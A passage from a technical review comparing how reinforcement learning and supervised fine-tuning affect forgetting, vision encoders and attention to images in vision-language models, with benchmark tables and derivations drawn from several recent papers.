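| SigLIP2, 1 billion | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

After PIVOT, the 400-million-parameter SigLIP2 outperformed the original 1-billion-parameter version. PIVOT also improved five older encoders, including CLIP (from 46.3 to 49.5) and MAE, an encoder that learned from images without captions (from 36.8 to 39.7).

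These results are evidence against the idea that training an encoder through a language model must make it less useful. They are weaker evidence about DPO, because more than half of each gain in the table also appears when the last stage uses SFT instead. The smaller SigLIP2, for example, gained 2.2 points with SFT and 3.2 with DPO. Both versions had already been through the earlier supervised stage, which used about 150 times as many examples. The group gives no score for the encoder after that stage alone, so DPO may have improved the encoder it received, or only harmed it less than SFT did.

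The gain also shrank when the group let the final training update the encoder. The original SigLIP2 then scored 54.5 and the PIVOT version 55.2, so ordinary further training removed most of the difference.

### Retraining an extracted encoder

*On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares fine-tuned vision encoders with the pretrained one, which a test of preservation requires. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-VL on a spatial reasoning task, once with SFT and once with GRPO, then took out the vision encoders and retrained them. The GRPO encoder performed about as well as the pretrained one, while the SFT encoder still did worse.

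Retraining helps distinguish representation drift from lost ability. If fine-tuning had only rearranged the features, further training should restore performance. The SFT encoder did not fully recover under this protocol, which suggests that it had lost some ability.

This is the best evidence so far that GRPO can leave an encoder's abilities intact. It comes from one model and one task, and it doesn't show that GRPO improves the encoder. The abilities may have survived because GRPO changed the encoder in the right ways or because it barely changed the encoder at all, and the evidence is consistent with both. A much longer or more aggressive run might give a different result.

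### Seven tasks in sequence

The other evidence for this view concerns the whole model. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven visual tasks, one after another, including science questions, reading text in photographs, geometry and questions about pathology slides. By the end of training, the score on each task had dropped from its best by an average of 2.3 points with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and 10.4 points with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

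The group tested general abilities before and after the whole sequence to see what the model had lost. The model had to write out its reasoning before answering.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | GRPO | ReMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (is a named object in the image?) | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| MMMU (college-level questions with images) | 52.1 | 40.1 | 54.2 | 48.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning, text only) | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 35.4 |

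GRPO kept or slightly improved all three. ReMax, another RL method, did not. It samples one answer per prompt and compares its reward with that of the model's most probable answer. The ReMax model lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro and scored 16.8 on geometry, against 37.7 for the base model. When told to answer without written reasoning, the same model beat the base model on all three benchmarks in the table. Its losses on those benchmarks therefore came from how it reasoned or presented its answers and are unlikely to reflect damaged vision.

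Lai and colleagues explain RL's advantage by the size of its updates. They define the forgetting risk $\mathcal{R}$ of an update as its squared size, weighted towards the directions in weight space that matter most for earlier tasks. Under some simplifying assumptions, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{RL}})\big] \approx \operatorname{Var}(r)\,\mathcal{R}(g_{\text{SFT}})$$

where $g$ is the gradient for one answer and $r$ its reward. For rewards between 0 and 1 the variance is at most 1/4, so an RL update should carry at most a quarter of the risk. (The group also writes that uncertain examples, where rewards vary most, receive gentler updates, but their formula gives those examples the larger ones.)

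The derivation does not fit GRPO, the paper's most successful method. It defines the advantage as the reward minus its mean, so the average squared advantage is the variance of the reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which makes the average squared advantage 1 in every group with mixed results. In the example of five clicks, the two hits have advantages of +1.22 and the three misses −0.82, and their squares sum to 5, for an average of 1. The factor of 1/4 therefore disappears, and something else must explain GRPO's stability.

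A further experiment suggests that the effect isn't specific to vision. A text-only Qwen2.5 model, which has no vision encoder, was trained on mathematics and then on medical questions. It lost 1.8 points to forgetting under GRPO and 10.4 under SFT.

Researchers still disagree about how general the low forgetting is. Lou and colleagues measured 20.0 points of forgetting under GRPO on ImageNet-R, and 20.7 when they switched to the newer Qwen2.5-VL. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the favourable results rely on outdated or narrow benchmarks.

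Mistral AI trained Magistral, a 2025 reasoning model, with RL on text alone, and its scores on image benchmarks mostly held or rose. This shows that the language model can change a good deal without losing its ability to use images. It does not test how RL affects a vision encoder, because text prompts send no gradient to the encoder.

### Learning jigsaw puzzles

In *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) chose a task that Qwen2.5-VL could not do before training. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and asked the model to list the pieces in the right order. The base models solved none of the 100 test puzzles. GRPO took 27,360 steps to bring the 3-billion-parameter model to 66 per cent. The model received a reward for each correctly placed piece, a bonus for a complete solution and a reward for the right format.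 SFT reached that level much faster. The group tried SFT with bare answers, with reasoning written by GPT-4o, and with correct answers sampled from the GRPO-trained model.

| 3-billion-parameter model | Steps | Jigsaw | RefCOCO (locating objects) | DocVQA (reading documents) | OCRBench (reading text) | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | – | 0 | 88.8 | 92.8 | 79.3 | 86.9 |
| GRPO | 27,360 | 66 | 88.4 | 91.5 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
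| SFT, bare answers | 200 | 53 | 6.1 | 81.6 | 65.9 | 85.9 |
| SFT, GPT-4o reasoning | 4,100 | 70 | 74.2 | 90.3 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| SFT, GRPO model's answers | 2,670 | 70 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 85.4 |

GRPO preserved nearly all of the model's earlier performance, although scores for all four old abilities in the table fell slightly. The run was long by usual standards, with about 440,000 sampled answers, but the researchers interrupted it every two passes through the data to reset the optimiser and the reference model, because prolonged training made the KL term explode. It was also shorter than Ye and colleagues' 400-step runs, which used about a million sampled answers and in which the model lost some grounding ability.

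Much of the fall on RefCOCO from 88.8 to 6.1 is due to a change in answer format. After SFT on bare jigsaw answers, which are lists of digits in square brackets, the model often gave such a list when asked to locate an object, but the benchmark requires labelled box coordinates. Its score on POPE, which needs only a yes or no, fell by 1.0. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the same training reduced the score on MMStar, a multiple-choice test, from 62.8 to 0.0, which is worse than guessing. Comparisons of RL with SFT will exaggerate the visual damage from SFT if they count answers in the wrong format as visual errors.

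The last row of the table suggests that the training answers matter more than the algorithm. SFT on the GRPO model's own correct answers lost 4.2 points on RefCOCO, compared with 14.6 for SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning. Zhang and colleagues explain this using the dot product of gradients from the argument for erosion, taken here between a new answer and an old one. Because the dot product is symmetric, if learning the old answer during pretraining made the new one more likely, reinforcing the new answer should also make the old one more likely. The base model did assign higher probability to the GRPO answers than to GPT-4o's, as this explanation requires. The explanation also assumes that these dot products have stayed roughly constant since pretraining.

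Their base-model scores are a rough check on Song and colleagues' GRPO test, which started from the same 3-billion-parameter model. On GQA, a test of questions about everyday photographs, the base model scored 60.1, compared with 59.2 after Song's GRPO run and 56.0 after the SFT run. On MMMU, the scores were 46.9, 46.4 and 44.0, in the same order. The two groups used different evaluation settings, so small differences mean little. But on these two tests, GRPO seems to have scored higher than SFT because it mostly avoided a drop from the base model's scores, and there is no sign that it improved on them.

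### How much depends on the SFT settings

If RL's advantage comes mainly from avoiding the damage SFT does, the size of that advantage depends on how carefully the researchers ran SFT. Lai et al. and Zhang et al. both used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL. In their DPO experiments, Song et al. used a learning rate five times as high for SFT as for DPO. Such gaps are common because the methods work best at different rates, but they also let SFT change the weights much more per update.

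The jigsaw experiments show how sensitive the SFT baseline can be to the learning rate. At the usual rate, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 74.2 on RefCOCO after 4,100 steps of SFT on GPT-4o's reasoning. At twice that rate, it scored 0.2 after only 300 steps. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports the same pattern across different learning rates and training lengths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of tiny photographs. High rates made SFT better at the new task but far worse elsewhere, while GRPO forgot little at any setting. This robustness is a practical advantage, but it is not the same as better vision.

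Careful settings can also reduce forgetting in SFT. *Fine-tuning VLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* reports that a low learning rate, or a limit on the number of trainable parameters, is enough to prevent forgetting on images unlike those in the training set. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) therefore tunes every method for both new-task performance and retention of old abilities before comparing them, and concludes in its subtitle that SFT "forgets far less than you think". Such tuning could shrink RL's lead over SFT, but it would not affect the comparisons of GRPO models with their own starting points.

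## The case that reinforcement learning changes how the language model uses the image

Some of the gains and losses described so far occurred in models whose vision encoder could not change, including the grounding losses that Ye and colleagues measured after training on gray canvases. On the third view, these cases are typical, because the encoder supplies about as much information after RL as before, and both gains and losses come from changes in how the language model uses that information.

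### Eleven checkpoints in four environments

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) tested this view most directly in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, by following the encoder and the language model through the same training run. (This is not the Zhang group that ran the jigsaw experiments.) They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with 150 steps of GRPO in each of four environments. The model must cross a grid without stepping into a hole in FrozenLake, combine two playing cards to make 12 in EzPoints, push boxes onto targets in Sokoban, and look for objects in simulated rooms in Navigation. Its success rate in FrozenLake rose from 15.62 to 78.13 per cent.

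The group also asked the model simple questions about still images from each environment, such as how many holes a map contains. Accuracy rose by up to about 11 percentage points during RL, but not after SFT on 2,400 expert games per environment, even though SFT used ten times the learning rate.

To find the source of the improvement, they saved the model at 11 checkpoints, including the untrained one, and trained probes on its features from the encoder's output, layer 17 of the language model (about halfway through) and layer 35 (the last). Each probe is a small two-layer network that predicts the answer to the question, here a number of holes from 0 to 8.

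In FrozenLake, the encoder probe's accuracy stayed between 65.56 and 68.89 per cent, while the layer 17 probe rose from 80.56 to 91.67 per cent and the layer 35 probe from 80.56 to 85.56. In Sokoban, where the question is how many boxes there are, the encoder probe stayed between 20.71 and 23.57 per cent while the layer 17 probe rose from 47.86 to 63.57. In EzPoints, the encoder probe was almost perfect from the start, so it had little room to improve. A second model, Qwen3-VL-4B, showed the same pattern in FrozenLake. Its encoder probe went from 72.22 to 71.11 per cent, while its accuracy on the questions rose from 42.22 to 51.89.

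Before RL, Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the right number of holes 28.89 per cent of the time, yet a probe could recover that number from layer 17 for 80.56 per cent of the test maps. The probe had the advantage of training on 720 labelled maps, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the model had much more information about the map than its answers reflected, as the third view requires.

The flat encoder curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The FrozenLake test set has only 180 maps, and the encoder probe's score ranges from 118 to 124 correct answers, so a small decline would be hard to tell from noise. In this model, all the information about the map at layer 17 came through the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain a good deal more than its probe could extract. Zhang and colleagues caution that stable probe accuracy does not rule out representation drift.

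### Whether the encoder was free to change

A frozen encoder would produce a flat curve whatever RL did, so the result depends on a setting that the paper does not report. Zhang and colleagues describe their SFT as full-parameter training, but they do not specify which parts of the model RL updated. (They do call the model "frozen" during probing, which means only that training the probes did not alter it.)

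The small movements in the encoder's curve do not show whether the encoder was trainable or frozen, because they could come from slight changes in its features or from the random starting weights of each new probe. If it was trainable, the experiment shows that 150 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ left this information about as easy to read as before. If it was frozen, the experiment does not test whether RL damages encoders, but the improvement in the answers must have come entirely from changes after the encoder.

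The runs were also fairly short. Each step used 16 starting positions with eight attempts at each, for a total of 19,200 attempts over the whole run (twice as many in Sokoban). The 400-step runs in which grounding declined used about a million answers.

### A small shift in attention

If the improvement arose in the language model, something there must have changed. Zhang and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. In every layer, a token takes a weighted average of information from the tokens before it, with weights that sum to 1. The group measured how much of this weight went to the image using Relative Attention per Token (RAPT):

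$$\text{RAPT}_{\text{image}} = \frac{\text{average attention received by an image token}}{\text{average attention received by any input token}}$$

A value of 1 means that image tokens' share of the attention equals their share of the input. Before RL, the value was 0.3397 for image tokens and 2.6979 for text tokens, so an average text token received about eight times as much attention as an average image token. After RL, the values were 0.3578 and 2.6600. These figures imply that image tokens made up about 72 per cent of the input and that their share of total attention rose from roughly 24.5 to 25.8 per cent.

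To test whether attention matters, the group raised it artificially in the untrained model. They added a constant $\lambda$ to the attention scores of the image tokens before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights:

$$\text{Attn}' = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + \lambda M\right)V$$

$QK^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$ contains the ordinary attention scores, $V$ contains the information the tokens pass on, and $M$ is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text. The constant $\lambda$ multiplies the attention weight of every image token by $e^\lambda$ before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. It therefore favours the image over the text without favouring any part of the image, and it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The group chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation and applied it in the second half of the language model's layers. The table gives the untrained model's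 accuracy on the questions, in per cent.

| Tokens favoured | FrozenLake | EzPoints | Sokoban | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.89 | 82.22 | 25.00 | 78.75 |
| Image | 33.89 | 83.33 | 27.86 | 80.50 |
| Text | 23.33 | 77.78 | 24.29 | 78.75 |

Favouring the image improved results in all four environments, by 1.1 to 5.0 points, while favouring the text worsened them in three. This is good evidence that the untrained model attended too little to the image for these questions.

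It is less clear that RL improved the answers in the same way. In a layer where the image receives 24.5 per cent of the attention, the smallest non-zero $\lambda$ that the group tried, 0.25, would raise this to about 29.4 per cent, a much larger increase than the average change under RL. The group also fitted $\lambda$ to example questions instead of choosing it from a list. In Sokoban, this raised image RAPT from 0.411 to 0.632. In FrozenLake, adding the fitted constant to the RL-trained checkpoints improved their answers by a further 6.1 to 11.7 points. Much of the available benefit therefore remained after RL, and most of RL's own improvement may have come from something other than a change in the total attention to the image. Zhang and colleagues claim only that attention is a contributing mechanism.

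### Which layers the gains depend on

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* found a similar shift in three families of public models, each trained with SFT and then RL. Attention from reasoning tokens to image tokens was higher after RL than after SFT, mainly in the middle and late layers of the language model.

The researchers tested whether the gain from RL depends on those layers. They divided the language model into thirds and repeated the RL training with one third frozen each time. Freezing the middle or late third removed most of the gain, while freezing the early third removed much less. Copying the RL-trained layers into the SFT model also improved it, mostly in reasoning and in connecting visual information to that reasoning. In a separate experiment, they swapped the visual tokens of two nearly identical images at one layer and checked whether the answer changed. The results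 indicated that simple recognition depends mainly on the early third.

Average benchmark scores rose steadily from the original model through SFT to RL, but their measure of vision itself did not. This measure counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the real image and wrongly with a black one, so a model that becomes better at answering without the image can score lower even if its vision is unchanged.

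A smaller result from *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark of basic visual puzzles, fits the same account. RL on 1,400 similar puzzles raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's overall accuracy by 4.8 points, but it helped least with visual tracking. *BabyVision* suggests this is because tracking is hard to put into words, while RL mainly encourages longer and better organised written reasoning.

### Training without images

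If RL mainly teaches the language model to reason, some of its benefit should appear even when the training images are missing. To test this, Ye and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with the real diagram, a written caption, no image or a gray canvas, three times each. The original model scored 0.175 on held-out problems with their diagrams and 0.090 with gray canvases. The table shows how much each kind of training added.

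| Training input | Gain, real diagrams at test | Share of the real-diagram gain | Gain, gray canvases at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | +0.238 | 1 | +0.019 |
| Caption | +0.171 | 0.72 | +0.024 |
| No image | +0.137 | 0.57 | +0.015 |
| Gray canvas | +0.125 | 0.52 | +0.014 |

For the 7-billion-parameter model, with one run of each kind, the share for gray canvases was 0.78 (interval 0.64 to 0.92).

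Learning to format answers does not explain the gain from gray training. The scoring program could already extract the original model's answer on 497 of the 601 problems, and on those problems the gray-trained models still improved 51 per cent as much as the models trained on real diagrams. Pair accuracy at reading the coordinate of a point marked with an arrow also rose, by 0.138 after gray training and by 0.143 after training on real diagrams. A model can't learn to read plots from gray rectangles, so the original model must already have had most of this ability, and training made it easier to use.

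Many supposedly visual questions also contain part of the answer in their text. On the multiple-choice questions of MathVerse, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 0.465 with the images and 0.394 without them, where guessing would give 0.260. It therefore kept (0.394 − 0.260) / (0.465 − 0.260) ≈ 0.65 of its above-chance accuracy without the images, whereas on MMStar it kept none.

In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the images or replaced them with blank ones. Scores under GRPO hardly fell, and the DAPO score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose by 3.5 points. They conclude that the policies had become "blind reasoners". That description is too broad for the results in the table, because the models trained on gray images gained almost nothing unless they had real diagrams at test time.

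### Needing the image without having learned from it

Suppose a diagram shows a right triangle with legs labelled 6 and 8, and the question asks for the longest side. The original model reads both labels correctly but adds them and answers 14. Practice on problems that state their numbers in the text could teach it to use Pythagoras's theorem instead and answer 10. The trained model would still fail if someone covered the diagram, because the numbers appear nowhere else, even though training taught it nothing new about reading images.

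A correctness reward cannot distinguish such a policy from one that has learned to look at the image more carefully. A test that only removes the image cannot distinguish them either, because both policies would fail it.

On changed images, the same kind of policy can behave like one with a damaged encoder. An accounting policy that has learned the button's old position might still use the screenshot to check that the invoice window is open. It would then do nothing on a blank screen, which shows that it depends on the image, but it would miss the moved button, as a policy with a damaged encoder might. The gray-trained models are a real example. With an unchanged encoder, they solved more geometry problems and needed the diagrams, but got worse at locating named points.

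Some researchers try to prevent this by changing the objective. Gao and colleagues add a term that rewards the model when its output probabilities change after they mask parts of the image, and another that penalizes changes after they add harmless noise. With these terms, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 69.7 over ten benchmarks, compared with 65.4 under plain GRPO. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) masks the patches that matter most for the question, collects the answers the current policy gives without them, and trains the policy to avoid those answers when given the full image.

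### Scenes that make looking necessary

Ye and colleagues kept standard GRPO and changed the training questions. One scene is a plot of eight labelled points. The question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate, without naming the point. That point is K8, at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. A twin scene has the same question and the same other seven points, but K8 is at (6, −1). K8 is still the lowest point, so the answer is now 6.

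To answer both versions correctly, the model has to compare the heights of the points, identify K8 and read its horizontal position. The group calls this "discovery". Other pairs change which point is lowest, or change the picture without affecting the answer, so the model can't succeed by treating every difference as important.

Without the images, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model guessed correctly in only 133 of 46,080 attempts. At that rate, about 1.4 per cent of five-answer groups would contain a correct answer, which leaves GRPO with very little to reinforce except the answer format. For 92.9 per cent of the training prompts, the model gave both right and wrong answers with the images and was right more often than without them, so GRPO could learn from the difference between the right and wrong answers.

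The group trained the 7-billion-parameter model on scenes with 8 or 12 points and tested it on new scenes with 20. When there were several independent runs, the table gives their average. Every test used real images.

| Training input | Steps | Runs | Discovery accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | – | 0.425 |
| Gray canvases | 30 | 4 | 0.393 |
| Real scenes with captions | 30 | 3 | 0.545 |
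| Real scenes | 30 | 4 | 0.746 |
| Real scenes | 100 | 1 | 0.875 |

A second run that continued to 100 steps reached 0.895. Training on gray images produced none of the gain here, although it had produced half or more of the gain on geometry problems.

The models trained with captions saw the same images as the models trained on scenes alone, and both groups earned nearly all of the available reward by step 30. But the captions often contained the answer, and the two groups learned quite different skills despite having almost the same final reward. The models trained with captions gained only 0.120 in discovery, compared with 0.323 for the corresponding runs without captions.

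The encoder and projector were frozen, and the saved visual weights were identical to the originals. The rise from 0.425 to 0.875 therefore came entirely from changes in the language model. Pair accuracy on the older grounding test also rose, from 0.768 to 0.948. Scores on marked plots and on tables changed by at most 0.053, so the improvement was mostly limited to finding points in plots.

The same training also reduced accuracy on ordinary visual questions. After 30 steps on constructed scenes alone, accuracy was 0.419, compared with 0.509 for the original model, and on the multiple-choice questions among them it fell from 0.640 to 0.325. Encoder damage cannot be the cause. Answer format may explain part of the loss, because the constructed questions never offer options. When the group replaced two thirds of the scenes with ordinary questions, the model kept its ordinary accuracy (0.519)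 and still gained 0.275 in discovery on the scenes used to track training, compared with a gain of 0.330 from constructed scenes alone.

These experiments can't show how much of such gains and losses comes from the encoder and how much from the language model when both are trainable, as they were in the 400-step runs.

### Attention that fades within one answer

The language model can also come to rely less on the image while generating a single answer. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) call this "visual forgetting" in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*. Hu and colleagues use the same term for lasting damage from training.

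In one test, three public reasoning models had to answer immediately when stopped at various points in their reasoning. Accuracy first rose as the models reasoned for longer, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak. GPT-5 classed 55.23 per cent of the mistakes made by one of the models, Vision-R1, as errors of perception, such as misread charts, and 33.05 per cent as errors of logic.

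In some cases the model had been right earlier in its reasoning. When the reasoning was cut off at 60 per cent of its length, 8.8 per cent of the wrong answers became correct, and 15.4 per cent became correct at one or more of four cut-off points. Some of these will be correct by chance, since each extra cut-off gives the model another attempt.

In an example from Vision-R1, the share of attention on the image fell steadily to a negligible level as the answer grew. When the group inserted the image again at four points in the answer, attention to it jumped each time, and average accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. This is consistent with the finding that RL increases attention to the image, because that finding compares checkpoints of a model, while the fading happens within one answer.

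Visual ability that fades during an answer returns with the next prompt. The model's weights don't change during an answer, so if training had erased the ability from them, it would be missing from the first word, and showing the image again would not restore it.

The fading does not require RL on long reasoning either. Tian and colleagues interrupted the reasoning of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model they started from, and asked it to judge simple claims about the image, such as whether a label is at the top of a triangle. As the reasoning got longer, its accuracy fell towards the 50 per cent expected from guessing. RL could still make the problem more harmful by training a model to reason at length before every answer. That may partly explain why the ReMax model in Lai and colleagues' experiments recovered its scores when told to answer directly.

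Their remedy, Vision-Anchored Policy Optimization (VAPO), makes such interruptions part of the training. At 20 random points in each sampled answer, the model has to judge a claim about the image. With $s_k = 1$ for a correct judgement at position $a_k$ in an answer of length $T$, and 0 for a wrong one, the perception reward is

$$R_{\text{perc}} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = e^{1.5\,a_k/T}$$

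A judgement at the end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the beginning. Training adds a tenth of this reward to the usual ones, but only if the model's final answer is correct. This prevents the model from earning the reward with short, wrong answers that leave no time for fading. After this training, its accuracy on the claims stayed near 90 per cent throughout the reasoning. It averaged 55.9 over ten benchmarks, compared with 51.5 for plain GRPO.

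The group also tried rewarding the model for attending to the image instead of using the judgements. On six of the benchmarks, this raised the average only from 51.6 to 51.8, while the perception reward raised it to 56.0. A model can attend more to an image without making better use of it, which is another reason to doubt that the small shift Zhang and colleagues measured explains most of the improvement from RL.

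## Whether training on the model's own answers and a KL penalty prevents forgetting

The erosion argument assumes that nothing preserves an unrewarded ability during training, but two features of ordinary GRPO might. The model trains on its own answers, which may keep it close to what it already does, and many runs add a KL penalty. Two papers from 2025 attribute RL's low forgetting to training on the model's own answers, and little of it to the KL penalty. A 2026 paper on multimodal models reports that models trained with RL still forget.

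### Why a model's own answers might protect it

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) observe in *RL's Razor* that most tasks have many correct solutions, some much closer than others to what the model already does. In a toy experiment, they take a small network that has learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, and train it further on the digits alone. Any even label counts as correct for an even digit. They measure forgetting as the accuracy the network loses on clothes.

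Suppose that for one picture of an even digit, the network gives the label 4 a probability of 0.40, the label 0 a probability of 0.10, and the odd labels 0.50 between them. SFT on labels that map every even digit to 0 moves all the probability to 0. RL samples labels from the network and rewards 4 and 0 alike, so in the idealised case it keeps their proportions and ends at 0.80 and 0.20. The distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$ is

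$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

which comes to log(1/0.10) ≈ 2.30 for SFT and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for RL. No policy that is always right can get below 0.69. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong samples always gives the closest fully correct distribution, and that under further conditions RL converges to the closest correct policy the network can represent. They acknowledge that real neural networks do not generally meet those conditions.

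In the toy experiment, the KL divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, closely predicted forgetting on the clothes. RL and SFT runs fell on the same curve, with an R² of 0.96. Changes in the weights or activations predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values of 0.34 to 0.58, which is a reason not to treat representation drift as lost ability. In a 3-billion-parameter text model trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71.

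In the toy experiment, the group also ran SFT on the fully correct labels closest to the original model's outputs, and it forgot less than RL did. If that generalises, RL's advantage in preserving abilities comes from the answers it trains on rather than from RL itself. The jigsaw study is consistent with this, since SFT on a GRPO model's answers kept most of the old skills.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with text models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B lost an average of 29.2 points on other tasks after SFT on a larger model's answers to an arithmetic game called Countdown, but gained 0.3 after GRPO on the same game. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older method without GRPO's group-based advantage, learned less but showed similarly little forgetting in most cases. Shenfeld's group likewise found that RL could ignore wrong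 answers entirely without causing more forgetting. Both results count against Lai and colleagues' explanation that the way RL weights its answers limits forgetting.

To prevent forgetting, the samples apparently have to come from a recent version of the model. When Chen and colleagues sampled answers once from the initial model and used the correct ones for SFT, the model still forgot badly. Sampling again at the start of every pass through the data mostly prevented this. The first result is hard to reconcile with the theorem in *RL's Razor*, which supports training on exactly such samples. A likely reason for the forgetting is that each prompt had at most five correct answers. A model trained on five fixed answers can learn their particular wording and move far from the distribution that produced them.

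On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting either. In a simulation, Chen's group represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves. RL moved the second curve onto its target and left the first nearly intact, but as the target got further from the starting point, RL began to cause forgetting too.

### What the KL penalty adds

Neither group thinks the KL penalty explains the low forgetting. Shenfeld's main RL runs did not use one. Chen's group compared GRPO with KL coefficients of 0.05 and zero and found about the same balance of learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained on following instructions.

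*RL's Razor* holds that staying close to the original model on the new task is what limits forgetting, whether or not a penalty enforces it. Chen's experiments cast doubt on this. The correlation between that divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. Qwen2.5-1.5B diverged by 34.9 when trained with GRPO on Countdown, but lost only 0.9 points on other tasks. After SFT on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions, it had diverged by just 3.0 but lost 14.0 points. This may be because the two divergences were measured on different prompts, and divergence on arithmetic prompts need not reflect how the model has changed on anything else.

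Nearly all of this evidence is from text. Shenfeld's group compared the internal features of its text models on Wikipedia paragraphs, using a measure related to CKA that looks at nearest neighbours. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, but this is not direct evidence about a vision encoder.

### Five recent tasks in a row

Luo, Wang and colleagues suspected that earlier multimodal studies had made it too easy for models to retain old abilities. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, they point out that Lai's group used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so its pretraining data may have included similar examples, and that the jigsaw study had only one new task. They assembled five tasks from datasets released between May and October 2025: medical images, routes through a grid, geometry, visual puzzles and financial charts.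 They favoured tasks on which the model scored poorly and gave the correct answers low probability.

Qwen3-VL models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters learned the tasks in that order. The 4-billion-parameter model trained for 300 steps on the first task and 600 on each of the others. Besides SFT and GRPO, the group ran Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, and GSPO, which clips the probability ratio of a whole answer instead of each token's. The plain GRPO runs had no KL penalty. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the five tasks, measured first on each task right after the model learned it and then on all five at the end.

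| Method | Just after each task | After all five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GRPO | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.29 | 44.70 | 10.59 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |

Every RL method caused less forgetting than SFT, but still a considerable amount. Forgetting was worst on the route task. Under GRPO, accuracy on this task rose to 46.1 per cent, then fell to 11.0 per cent after the geometry training, below the untrained model's 20.8 per cent.

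The KL penalty reduced forgetting in Luo and colleagues' results, although they write that it fails to mitigate forgetting and only hinders learning. On the 4-billion-parameter model, it reduced the drop by two fifths and hardly reduced learning. On the smaller model, the drop shrank from 11.6 points to 6.5, but partly because the model had learned less and so had less to lose. That model also finished two points lower with the penalty than without it (42.3 against 44.3). The tables have no error bars, so it is hard to say more than that the penalty helped somewhat but did not solve the problem.

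Scores on eleven benchmarks that were not used in training are the more relevant test of pretrained abilities. Here are the average and a selection of the scores for the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Benchmark | Before training | SFT | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all eleven | 59.5 | 44.9 | 53.1 | 50.9 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 56.9 | 51.3 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| MMStar (questions that need the image) | 58.9 | 54.7 | 61.2 | 61.1 |
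| DocVQA (reading documents) | 65.0 | 48.4 | 54.8 | 55.0 |
| CharXiv (describing charts) | 71.6 | 40.6 | 53.7 | 48.3 |
| CountBenchQA (counting objects) | 82.9 | 66.8 | 70.1 | 68.0 |
| RealWorldQA (spatial questions on real scenes) | 68.2 | 51.2 | 47.6 | 59.9 |

The average score also fell under GRPO at the other two model sizes, from 50.1 to 43.9 and from 59.7 to 55.0. SFT was worse on average at every size, though not on every test. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the DocVQA score fell from 68.2 to 66.1 under SFT and to 43.3 under GRPO.

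### What the lost points can mean

Scores fell by ten points in document reading and eighteen in chart description, but these losses do not show which part of the model was damaged. They look like what the erosion view predicts, and Luo's group states that it optimised the full model in every run, so the vision encoder was presumably free to change. However, the group did not test the encoder separately or repeat the runs with it frozen. The gray-canvas experiments showed that a model can lose visual accuracy without any change to its encoder.

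The RL reward also gives a reason to suspect the form of the answers. It subtracted half a point from any output shorter than 20 words, to stop the model from collapsing into very short responses, but DocVQA answers are usually just a word or a number. After 2,700 steps of training to write longer answers, the model could lose points on documents it reads correctly, depending on how the scoring program extracts an answer.

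The starting DocVQA score of 65.0 is also odd, because the jigsaw study measured 92.8 for the model's older and smaller predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The two groups must have prompted or scored the test differently, and something other than poor visual ability probably lowered the score here.

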